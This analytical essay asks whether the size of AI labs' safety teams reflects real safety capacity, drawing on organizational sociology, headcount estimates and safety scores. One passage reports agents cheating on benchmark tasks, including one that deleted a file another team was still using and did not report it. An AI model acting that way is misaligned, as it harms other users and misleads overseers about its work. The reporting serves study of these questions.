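# Does the size of an AI lab's safety team show how much safety capacity it has?

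## What safety teams do, and how a team can exist without influence

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have safety teams, whose main job is to find, reduce or assess the harm those models could cause. The companies mention these teams when politicians, journalists or customers ask how seriously they take risk, and critics reply that the teams are small. Both sides treat the number of staff as evidence of whether anyone inside the company could find a dangerous flaw in a model and delay the model's release until the flaw was fixed. Sociologists have studied a general version of this question since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and personnel departments, and their findings give some reason to doubt that the number of staff is good evidence.

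Outsiders use headcount, the number of people in a team, because they can estimate it. With patience, anyone can put together a rough count from job advertisements, professional profiles and the companies' own statements, then compare labs or years. Influence is much harder to observe. When a safety researcher persuades a product manager to hold a feature back for two weeks, nobody outside the company hears of it, and when the researcher fails, outsiders usually don't hear of that either. Unfortunately, the companies know that outsiders are looking at headcount.

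### The staff, and the steps to a release

Safety staff in an AI lab do roughly four kinds of work, though titles differ and one person may do two of the jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make a model do what its developers intend, and how to tell whether it does. They mostly produce methods and papers, some of which influence how the next model is trained. Dangerous-capability testers try to find out what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own, for instance whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Safeguards staff train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and look for abusive accounts. Policy and ethics reviewers write the rules for acceptable use and examine products for harms such as unfair treatment or loss of privacy. Content moderators and information-security staff do related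 work outside these four groups, and a headcount that includes them can be far larger.

The steps from training a model to releasing it vary between labs, but the outline is fairly standard. Engineers train the model on a very large amount of data, then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Testers examine unfinished versions as well as the final one, usually following the lab's safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. If the tests suggest the model has one of those capabilities, safeguards staff have to put the matching defences in place, and other testers, some from outside the company, try to break them. Someone writes up the results, and a senior manager or a committee then decides whether to release the model, release it to a few customers first, or wait.

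That choice is the deployment decision most people have in mind, but there are others. An earlier one, which outsiders rarely notice, is whether to let the company's own employees start working with the model. After launch, staff watch for misuse while the company decides whether to widen access or add features. Safety staff have work to do at nearly every step, but a list of their names doesn't show whether they have any say in the decisions.

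### Safety capacity

What outsiders would like to know about is safety capacity: a lab's ability to detect a serious problem in a model, to fix it, and to delay or stop a release when the fix has not worked. These abilities depend on one another in a way that a little arithmetic makes plain. Let *d* be the chance that staff detect a given serious problem before release, *f* the chance that they then fix it in time, and *s* the chance that management holds the release if they have not. The chance that the problem never reaches the public is

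*d* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*).

In an invented example, a lab's staff detect 80% of serious problems and fix half of those in time, and management holds the release for a fifth of the problems that were detected but not fixed. The lab then keeps 48% of serious problems from the public. If it doubles its testing staff and detection rises to 90%, the figure rises to 54%. If earlier discovery also leaves more time for repair, and the share fixed rises from 50% to 60%, the figure is about 61%. If the lab had hired nobody, and management had instead held the release for four-fifths of the detected but unfixed problems, the figure would have been 72%.

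With different numbers, hiring would be the better choice. A lab that detects only one problem in ten can fix at most 10% of its problems, however willing its managers are to wait, so it should recruit testers. Team size mainly affects detection. It has some effect on repair and almost none on whether anyone will hold a release, so even a large, skilled and hard-working team can leave *s* unchanged.

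Why would a company pay for a safety team that has no influence? One might expect a company to act on the team's results if it wants the safety work, and to save the salaries if it doesn't.

### Structures that outsiders expect

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the most influential explanation of how a team can exist without influence. It set out to correct the common-sense view that a company has a department because the work requires it. Earlier studies of organizations had repeatedly found rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out, and evaluation systems too vague to control anything. Since formal structure so often failed to coordinate work, its spread needed another explanation.

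Their explanation starts outside the organization, with public opinion, professional training, the law and the courts' idea of negligence. These all come to include a picture of what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a research unit and qualified accountants. Meyer and Rowan call these pictures myths, though they need not be false, because people take them for granted without checking in each case whether the structure does what it is for.

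An organization that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy. Investors lend to it more readily, officials leave it alone, and its staff feel they work somewhere respectable. An organization without the structure looks negligent, which hurts it with insurers and in court. These effects don't depend on whether the structure works. Meyer and Rowan include safety departments among their examples, along with No Smoking signs, which protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence "regardless of their enforcement".

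The structure that gives an organization legitimacy also gets in the way of its work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and following them takes time and money that the organization would rather spend on what it sells. The easier course is to keep the structure and let the work go on with as little contact between the two as possible, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Rejecting the structure would give up the legitimacy, and cutting ties with the outsiders who demand the structure is difficult because the organization needs to trade with them. Admitting that the structure doesn't suit the work would discredit the structure, and promising reform would concede that the current arrangement is bad.

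Close inspection would undermine a decoupled structure, so the organization avoids inspecting it. Managers delegate the task to professionals and don't supervise them. The organization keeps its goals vague and collects no data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. More surprisingly, outsiders such as trustees, accrediting agencies and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value, because a real inspection would be expensive and might embarrass everyone. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, even question the usual assumption that policymakers want more than a gesture.

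A ceremonial structure is a team, post or policy that an organization keeps mainly because outsiders expect it, regardless of its effect on the work. The theory of such structures is directly relevant to counting safety staff.

Meyer and Rowan observe that accountants often cannot say what a service department produces, so they value it at what its staff and services would cost on the open market. Meyer and Rowan's examples include safety departments. Headcount similarly shows what a lab has bought, and the reader has to assume that the purchase does some good.

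Organizations in the same industry face similar outside expectations, so their formal structures come to look alike, though what they do may differ a great deal. If AI labs follow this pattern, they will end up with similar safety teams and published frameworks, but that similarity would not be evidence that they act alike.

The theory doesn't require bad faith either. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence people place in such structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work informally. An executive who praises the safety team to a parliamentary committee may be sincere.

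Meyer and Rowan's 1977 article is theoretical. They offer six propositions, illustrate them and suggest how others might test them, but don't test them themselves. They also decline to say whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. Their argument shows that a safety team without influence would not be strange, since organizations have ordinary reasons to create one.

### Offices as an answer to unclear law

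Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed something like this process at work in American companies after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, Edelman's 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" argues that companies are left to work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures, and is weakly enforced. Companies responded to the Act by creating new offices and posts. An office is a visible sign of effort, and once one company's version had withstood or avoided a legal challenge, others were likely to copy it.

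In a second article, published in 1999, Edelman and two colleagues followed the process into the courts. Many employers had set up internal grievance procedures because they believed these would protect them from liability, not because anyone had found that the procedures reduced discrimination. Some judges nevertheless came to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort, and so in effect judged companies by a standard the companies had written. Other judges did not accept this evidence and held the employer liable.

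This is perhaps the more worrying half of Edelman's work for AI, because there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough. If regulators, investors and journalists instead check whether a lab has a safety team, they will be using a test that came from the companies they are judging, and they may keep using it long after people have forgotten where it came from.

### Two kinds of gap

So far, decoupling has meant that an organization does not follow a policy it has formally adopted. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling. They argue that it has drawn attention away from means-ends decoupling, which is now more common and does more damage. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out its policy, but the practice has little to do with the result it is supposed to bring about.

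A safety team can suffer from either kind of decoupling. Policy-practice decoupling would occur if a lab promised in its framework that testers would examine every major model before release, but then moved a release forward to compete with a rival's launch and left half the tests unfinished. Means-ends decoupling would occur if the testers completed every test on schedule and published a long report, but the tests didn't cover the real danger. For example, the testers might ask the model factual questions about dangerous pathogens, when the real danger is the step-by-step help it gives a determined user over several weeks. The lab would have kept its promise without making its users any safer.

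An outside auditor with access to the records can catch the first lab by comparing its promise with the dates. The second lab would pass the same audit. To catch it, the auditor would need to judge which tests predict harm, and specialists disagree about that. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers of corporate social responsibility, who have studied whether companies carry out their programmes, should now study what the programmes do for society and the environment.

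*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with ethics staff at technology companies, describes AI ethics as a good candidate for a gap between means and ends. It relies on Bromley and Powell, who argue that demands for transparency have made an openly broken promise look like a moral failure, so companies take more care to do what they have said. They argue that the gap between means and ends flourishes instead where outcomes are hard to measure, outside expectations are fragmented, and people inside the organization champion an outside cause.

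On Bromley and Powell's account, internal champions, meaning staff who sincerely care about the work, are among the conditions for means-ends decoupling. Their presence makes it more likely that the tests get done, but it does not make the tests measure the right thing or give anyone a reason to act on them. This weakens a common defence of AI labs, which is that many of their employees joined because they worry about the technology, even though that is very likely true.

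A company can still commission a review and leave its advice unused. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organization did not implement. The figure includes auditors who had this happen only once, so it doesn't measure how often organizations ignore advice, but it does show that the experience is common among auditors.

Bromley and Powell list three consequences of means-ends decoupling. Organizations that cannot tell whether an activity works try to monitor and evaluate it more closely, which makes their internal structures more complex. They also reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. Because of the first consequence, a safety department's growth alone does not show that it can do more. A department that adds staff, sub-teams and review boards every year may be gaining capacity,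 or it may be unable to tell whether its work does any good and keep adding people to find out.

### When to expect a hollow team

Together, these works suggest that a team without influence is most likely to exist where outside pressure is strong, results are hard to observe, and the team's purpose conflicts with the main business. AI labs meet the first condition and partly meet the other two.

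Ali and colleagues describe how technology companies came under pressure and began to hire ethics experts during the "techlash" of the late 2010s, when public trust in the companies fell and Congress called their executives to testify. They note that the meaning of ethics in computing was vague and contested. Companies therefore had to decide for themselves what would satisfy their critics, much as the employers Edelman studied had to decide what would count as compliance.

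In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressures still differed in how and why their practice departed from their policy. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some of these gaps were deliberate and others emerged unplanned. Two AI labs that face the same critics and legislators may therefore have very different safety teams, and a team may lack influence without anyone having intended it.

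Frank Wijen's *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* associates means-ends decoupling especially with fields where practices, causality and performance are all hard to observe. The paper is about voluntary sustainability standards, but the description fits AI safety fairly well. Confidentiality agreements hide labs' practices. The effect of safety work is hard to isolate because nobody can release the same model twice, once with the work and once without. Performance is hard to observe because success means that something didn't happen.

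Some safety work is easier to judge than other work, though. Once a model is public, thousands of people try to get past its safeguards, and many of them publish what they find, so a safeguards team that does poor work will hear about it within days. An ethics reviewer who misses a slow, diffuse harm may never hear about it, and an alignment researcher who studies the behaviour of future models has no results to show until those models exist. If teams are more likely to lack influence when their work is hard to observe, there is more reason to worry about ethics review and long-range research than about safeguards. A single figure for "safety staff" combines all three.

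Meyer and Rowan place organizations along a range. At one end are producers of easily judged goods, whose customers inspect and control what they get. At the other are schools, government bureaucracies and research units, which depend on the confidence of outsiders. An AI lab as a whole belongs at both ends. Customers compare new models within hours and move to a better one, but they have no comparable way of telling which lab's testers were more thorough. Managers will therefore feel customers' judgement of their models every week, but hardly ever feel any judgement of their testing.

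The third condition, conflict with the business, holds least consistently, because a lot of safety work helps sell the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further, came partly out of alignment research and helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots that people would pay for. A company doesn't need outside pressure to fund work like that. It also has a commercial interest in finding faults before its customers do.

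The lab's interests and the public's diverge when a fault is still unfixed on the launch date. A delay costs the lab revenue and gives rivals time, while the benefit goes largely to people who will never know they were at risk. The theory therefore suggests a lab that seriously tries to detect problems and fixes many of them, but has only a ceremonial arrangement for stopping a release. In the earlier arithmetic, *d* and *f* could both be high while *s* stays near zero. Such a lab is harder to spot than one whose safety team does no real work, because a visitor who spent a week with the testers would rightly be impressed.

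### When a structure kept for show becomes real

There is also good evidence that people hired to keep up appearances can gain real influence. In 2010, the sociologist András Tilcsik published a study of a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a modern budgeting procedure on paper while its officials kept allocating money in the old way. To maintain the paper procedure, the agency had to hire people who understood it, and these recruits, unlike their older colleagues, believed in it. As they grew in number and gained positions of authority, they got the agency to budget in the way its documents described.

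Tim Hallett's study of an American elementary school, also from 2010, describes a faster and more disruptive case. Teachers there had long run their classrooms as they chose, despite the school's official language of accountability. When a new principal began to enforce accountability, practice came into line with policy and turmoil followed. According to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference work, when "myths become incarnate" the tighter link between policy and practice can produce uncertainty and conflict, and an organization can lose legitimacy if its members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere.

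Kelly and Dobbin describe a larger case in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*. In the 1970s, active enforcement of an ambiguous law led American employers to hire equal opportunity specialists. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but by then the specialists' programmes had supporters inside the companies, notably the specialists themselves, and many continued under the new name of diversity management. On a simple reading of the theory, the specialists should have disappeared along with the pressure that had led companies to hire them.

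These findings show that we can't assume a safety team does nothing just because the company founded it for public relations. Teams change as they recruit people with convictions, who make friends in other departments and learn where decisions are made. A safety team created in response to hostile newspaper articles could have former members running product groups five years later.

These studies do not show that this usually happens, however. Tilcsik and Hallett each studied a single organization. Kelly and Dobbin's case is broader, but it shows only that programmes survived, and a programme can survive for decades without doing much for the people it is meant to protect. Edelman concluded roughly this about civil rights offices in her 2016 book *Working Law*. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of the book, leaves the conditions under which symbolic structures might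 be effective as a question for future research.

The mechanism may also be weaker in AI labs than in a government agency because it takes time. Recruits have to stay long enough to be promoted, and their alliances have to survive the next reorganization. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganization at technology companies kept breaking up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. On the other hand, AI labs have grown so fast that an early employee can reach a senior position in two or three years, and skilled safety researchers are scarce enough to have some bargaining power. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

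### Rival predictions

The two accounts lead to different expectations about the facts an outsider might hope to collect. Besides size, the obvious ones are a team's budget and its reporting line. The reporting line is the chain of managers above the team, and it determines who sets the team's goals and pay. It differs from a decision right, which is a formal power over a release, such as the power to be consulted, sign off, veto or appeal to the board.

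| | If the team is mainly ceremonial | If the team adds to safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Grows after scandals, new laws and rivals' announcements; releases go ahead as before | Grows with the number and power of the lab's models; as it grows, more releases change or slip |
| Reporting line | Leads to public affairs or to the executive who answers for the launch date, or leads high up without any decision right | Leads to someone who loses nothing by a delay; disagreements reach the top before launch |
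| Budget | Covers salaries, papers and events; testers get whatever computing power and days remain | Covers computing power and testing time, which managers reserve before they fix a launch date |

If ceremonial teams tend to gain real influence over time, as Tilcsik's findings suggest, a team's size should be a poor guide to its influence in the first years and a better one later, provided the same people are still there. Average length of service would then be worth knowing alongside headcount. A team that had doubled in size but replaced most of its members would be a worse sign than a smaller team that had kept them.

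The reporting line is the hardest of the three to interpret. A company would have its safety team report directly to the chief executive or the board if it wanted the team to have real authority, but also if it wanted to look good to the public. A direct line is therefore informative only if the team also has a decision right and has used it.

Budget is useful as a measure partly because hardly anyone outside the lab can see it. A company that spends for appearances will spend where people are looking, so its safety effort should be thinner where the public can't see it. Such a company may have many safety staff and a respectable place for them on the organization chart, but give them very little computing time in the week before a launch. A lab that intends to act on what its testers find has no reason to show this pattern. Comparing visible and hidden effort would become somewhat less useful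 if outsiders began asking every lab for its testing budget, since that figure would then be on display too.

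## Counting the safety staff

Outsiders have tried harder to measure a safety team's size than its reporting line or budget. Their figures differ so much that OpenAI ranks last of three labs in a count from 2025 and first in one from March 2026.

### Two counts of the same labs

The earlier count comes from a survey of the whole field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists 70 organizations that do technical AI safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each. It estimates 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in a new team at Meta. xAI is not on the list. McAleese told a reader that he looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and the research its people had produced, and that the final figure was "an intuitive guess".

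The later count comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called her count "a rough estimate". The column's free opening paragraphs contain no figures, so the totals here are second-hand, from an unsigned summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. It gives about 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but doesn't make clear whether those figures are Olson's.

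If they are hers, subtraction leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. OpenAI would then have the most safety staff even if all 170 worked at one of them.

The second count is more than 13 times the first, and the difference in dates explains very little of that gap. McAleese found that the number of people in technical AI safety was growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 15 would have become 18 a year later, and even doubling would have brought the team only to 30.

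Most of the gap must therefore come from differing definitions. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Olson wrote of "safety-oriented roles", and Mentat complains that the term has no definition and might cover alignment research, adversarial testing, policy, and trust and safety, the work of policing how people use a product. OpenAI has very many users, so it probably needs a lot of people to write usage rules and look for abusive accounts. A broad definition would favour it over a lab with fewer users.

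OpenAI has the fewest safety staff of the three labs in McAleese's count, even with policy and other non-technical staff included. McAleese listed non-technical staff separately, with 10 at OpenAI, 10 at Google DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic. Adding them brings OpenAI to 25 and the other two labs to 40 each.

The gap's unevenness matters more than its size. The broader definition multiplies OpenAI's figure by 13 and the combined figure for the other two labs by about 2.4. If it had multiplied every lab's figure by the same amount, the labs would have stayed in the same order. Some of the difference may arise because Google can leave part of the work to staff outside DeepMind, whom a count of DeepMind would miss, while OpenAI has to employ such people itself.

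McAleese probably also undercounted the people he meant to count. One reader was surprised that his numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. A third noticed that McAleese always revised past years upwards, suggesting that he had missed people at first, and said the true current numbers might be 50% to 100% higher than his figures. McAleese gave other reasons for the revisions, but agreed that he could be underestimating the big labs because they had grown quickly and might have many employees who worked on safety only some of the time. Even doubling his figure for OpenAI would bring it only to 30.

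This dataset also can't show whether a lab's team has grown, because it has only one number for each organization. The growth model applies that number to every year since the organization was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. McAleese conceded that this was probably too high.

### Staff pages, survey answers and filings

Counting safety staff from team pages and LinkedIn profiles produces errors that even careful checking can't remove. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they work on. Some people have no profile, and others don't update theirs for months after changing jobs. People also differ on whether to count a researcher who spends two days a week on safety as one person, 0.4 of a person, or nobody.

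Checking publications as well as job titles, as McAleese did, helps find safety researchers whose titles are vague. But it makes a lab that lets its safety researchers publish seem to have more of them than a lab that keeps the same work internal.

The companies could settle the matter, since they know whom they employ. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked them in a survey for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The survey was better designed than either of the counts above. The institute gave examples of what it meant by technical safety research and told companies to count each person once, by primary team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's refusals, from longer-term research.

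Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+", all in a team for immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were on them. Anthropic introduced its list by citing its "origin as a safety research lab". OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, including dangerous-capability evaluations, mechanistic interpretability and automated alignment research.

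OpenAI's list casts some doubt on the lowest estimate, because 15 people spread over eight subteams would average fewer than two each. OpenAI may have hired since 2025, and one person may work on several projects, but 15 still looks too small for what the company describes.

The numbers may be missing because the teams are embarrassingly small. But a lab with a large team also has reasons to keep quiet, because rivals recruit from it and critics would argue about who belongs in the total. The answers show that a company can respond to a direct question about headcount with a list of team names, which doesn't reveal whether each team has two people or thirty.

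Securities filings are a better source for one part of the calculation, the total number of employees, because a company that misstates a material fact in a filing can expect lawsuits. Under American rules, companies that sell shares to the public must give their number of employees where this is material, but disclosing how many work on safety is voluntary. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its shares went on sale, describes the company's governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of its board. These governance details don't show how many employees work on safety.

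Total headcount matters because critics usually quote safety staff as a share of all staff. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts Anthropic's total at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. Dividing McAleese's figure of 40 by that total gives 0.8%, which is meaningless because the 40 dates from 2025 and the company was growing fast.

Even when the dates match, the safety share of staff can fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees, or 5%. If it hires 1,000 salespeople, the share drops to 3.3%, though the same 100 people are doing the same work. Whether the drop is a bad sign depends on what effect the salespeople have. If they double the number of customers, the safeguards staff have more to monitor and the lower share reflects a real strain on them, but the alignment researchers' workload may not change.

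### Publications and job advertisements

Since the companies won't give numbers, some outsiders have looked at other evidence, such as what the labs publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tested the common belief that Anthropic puts more of its effort into safety than OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

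Anthropic's share of safety items fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023, and that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic afresh by their output might rank them equally. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

One reader soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program apparently hadn't searched. If the researchers had moved their posts there, that alone could produce a falling share. Finke agreed and said a second version would be needed. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look low.

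The same reader's more damaging objection, which a second version could not fix, was that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Finke asked whether the successful results came out anyway after six months or so, and the reader said they rarely do. Safety's share of published papers is therefore calculated from too small a total. If a lab produces 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers, but publishes all of the first and 10 of the second, safety makes up 67% of its published output and 20% of its real output. The published share would be even higher if the lab withheld more of its capability papers.

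This objection seems to me — no, to any reader who follows the arithmetic — decisive against using the study to compare labs.

 It does less harm to a comparison of one lab with its own past, provided the lab's publishing habits haven't changed.

Job advertisements are at least current. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the leading labs' open roles in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research institute. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, having grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

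They give OpenAI's 21 open roles for its chip project as 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings in all. Research made up 7% of those, or about 50 posts. Safety research would be some part of that 50, but the published breakdown doesn't list it separately, and safeguards or policy posts may be in other categories.

Denain and Hutcheson caution that job advertisements are limited evidence of a team's size. An advertisement describes a job the company wants to fill, so a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. One listing can lead to ten hires or to none. Safety advertisements can also increase while the team shrinks, because a lab whose researchers are resigning will advertise more posts than a lab whose researchers stay.

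### How noisy counts hide a real relation

Errors in the figures would make the relation between labs' safety headcounts and a measure of their results look weak, even if team size mattered a good deal. Finding hardly any relation between the two would therefore not show that size doesn't matter.

Let *T* be a lab's true safety staffing and *U* its true safety results. The person counting staff records *X* = *T* + *e*, and the person testing models records *Y* = *U* + *g*, where *e* and *g* are random errors, unrelated to each other and to the true values. Such errors don't change, on average, how far the two sets of figures rise and fall together. They do make each set more spread out. A correlation is the first quantity divided by a measure of the second, so it shrinks towards zero:

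observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*).

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its figures that comes from real differences between labs. Statisticians use reliability in the attenuation formula, which shows how much measurement error weakens a correlation.

In an invented example, true staffing and true results have a correlation of 0.6, which is strong by the standards of social science. The headcounts have a reliability of 0.4 and the test results 0.5. The observed correlation will be the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.5, which is about 0.27. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 20 labs with perfect measures, but more than 100 with these.

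The two counts described earlier can't be used to estimate the reliability of real headcounts and correct for it, because they don't measure the same thing. The usual way to estimate reliability is to have two people count independently and see how well their figures agree. For the three labs that appear in both counts, the correlation is negative however one divides the 170 people between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the formula that corrects for unreliability can't use a negative value.

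The assumption of random, unrelated errors is also doubtful here. If a lab publishes a lot of safety research, anyone who counts its safety staff from publications will overestimate the headcount, and reviewers who read those publications will grade the lab generously. Because both errors are upward, they can create a correlation where none exists. Finke himself described the publication study as an "accurate measurement of a variable" with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know, and the attenuation formula can't correct for that either.

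### Setting the counts beside results

The Future of Life Institute's grades are the most obvious results to try. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33.

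For the four labs on both lists, McAleese's headcounts have a correlation of about 0.8 with these scores, but this falls to about 0.5 without Meta.

The Future of Life Institute's grades depend partly on whether a company has a safety team. The indicators include technical safety research, which a lab can't do without researchers, and whether the company took part in the survey. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and advised the company to build one. If a small team lowers the grade directly, a correlation between team size and grade is not evidence that larger teams make models safer. The grades also cover many things that have little to do with staffing, such as watermarks, military contracts and who can halt a release. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agreed, which they would need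 to know to estimate how reliable the scores are.

Tests of the models themselves avoid the circularity. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

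| Lab | Technical safety researchers, 2025 estimate | Safety staff, March 2026, as reported | Index score, July 2026 | Cheating rates of some models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 together with Google DeepMind, by subtraction | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
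| Google DeepMind | 30 | see Anthropic | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | not listed | two or three | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The table supports opposite conclusions about staffing and honesty, depending on which count is used. In the March 2026 count, the lab with the most safety staff has the most honest agents, and the lab with almost none has nearly the least honest. Among the three labs in the 2025 count, the one with the fewest safety researchers has the most honest agents.

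The Google column, so to speak, is the more instructive one.

 

Google DeepMind made both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, but Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, even though Gray Swan dates those two models only six days apart. A change in headcount could not have caused that difference in six days. The cause must be something about how the company built or trained each model, which a single staffing figure for the whole lab can't capture.

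The rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank relative to the OpenAI models or Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. But the gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by this imprecision.

A different test would rank the labs differently. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A safety team could reasonably work on cheating or prompt injection, and a lab may have put its people on one and neglected the other. Someone who wants to show that headcount predicts safety, or that it doesn't, can choose among different headcounts, different models and 17 of Gray Swan's benchmarks.

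### What four or five labs can show

A correlation across five labs has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and one across four labs has to exceed 0.95. In the invented example above, even a perfect relation between staffing and results would appear as a correlation of about 0.45, so a comparison of five labs would nearly always miss it. Finding no significant relation among the leading labs is therefore almost no evidence that staffing and results are unrelated.

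A single unusual lab can also determine whether the two headcounts appear to agree. They are negatively correlated across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adding xAI, and assuming that McAleese would also have found two or three people there, makes the correlation positive for almost any division of the 170, even though the counts for the three larger labs disagree as much as before.

Testing more models doesn't solve this. Gray Swan has tested 20 models for cheating, but models from the same lab share managers, training methods and safety staff, so they are not 20 independent cases. The labs also differ in other ways. A rich company can afford more safety researchers, but also better training data, more testing time and more engineers to fix what goes wrong. If its models behave well, five labs are far too few to tell which of these made the difference.

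A few cases can still refute the claim that having a real safety team guarantees that every model will behave well. Google DeepMind has such a team by any count, and it released a model that cheated in most of its test runs.

Very large differences in staffing are informative too. Different definitions and the usual undercount are unlikely to explain the gap between a team of two or three people and a team of 200. Three people can't test a new model for help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and deceptive behaviour in the few weeks before a launch, and also fix what they find. Having so few staff limits how many problems the lab can detect on its own. We can't draw a similar conclusion from a difference between 100 and 200 people when different people counted the teams under different definitions.

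Counts are more useful when the same person tracks one lab over several years using one definition. Many of the errors then stay roughly constant, so a fall from 60 people to 30 probably reflects a real decline in safety staff, unless a reorganization has moved the other 30 under a different title. Such counts still show only how one lab's staffing has changed. To learn whether staffing predicts results in general, researchers have to study industries with hundreds or thousands of comparable organizations and better records of harm.

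## What staffing and reporting lines predict in other industries

Banks have the best records for testing whether staffing and reporting lines predict results. Hundreds of American banks publish accounts every year, and they all went through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, so researchers can check which banks lost least and how those banks had organized the people responsible for risk. Banks also resemble AI labs in that some staff earn money by taking risks and others have the job of restraining them. Employers' attempts to reduce discrimination provide a second body of evidence, with annual figures covering three decades. In the main studies in both fields, researchers recorded whether a risk officer or diversity manager existed and, for banks, how much rank, pay and independence that person had, but they didn't count staff.

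### Rank and pay in banks

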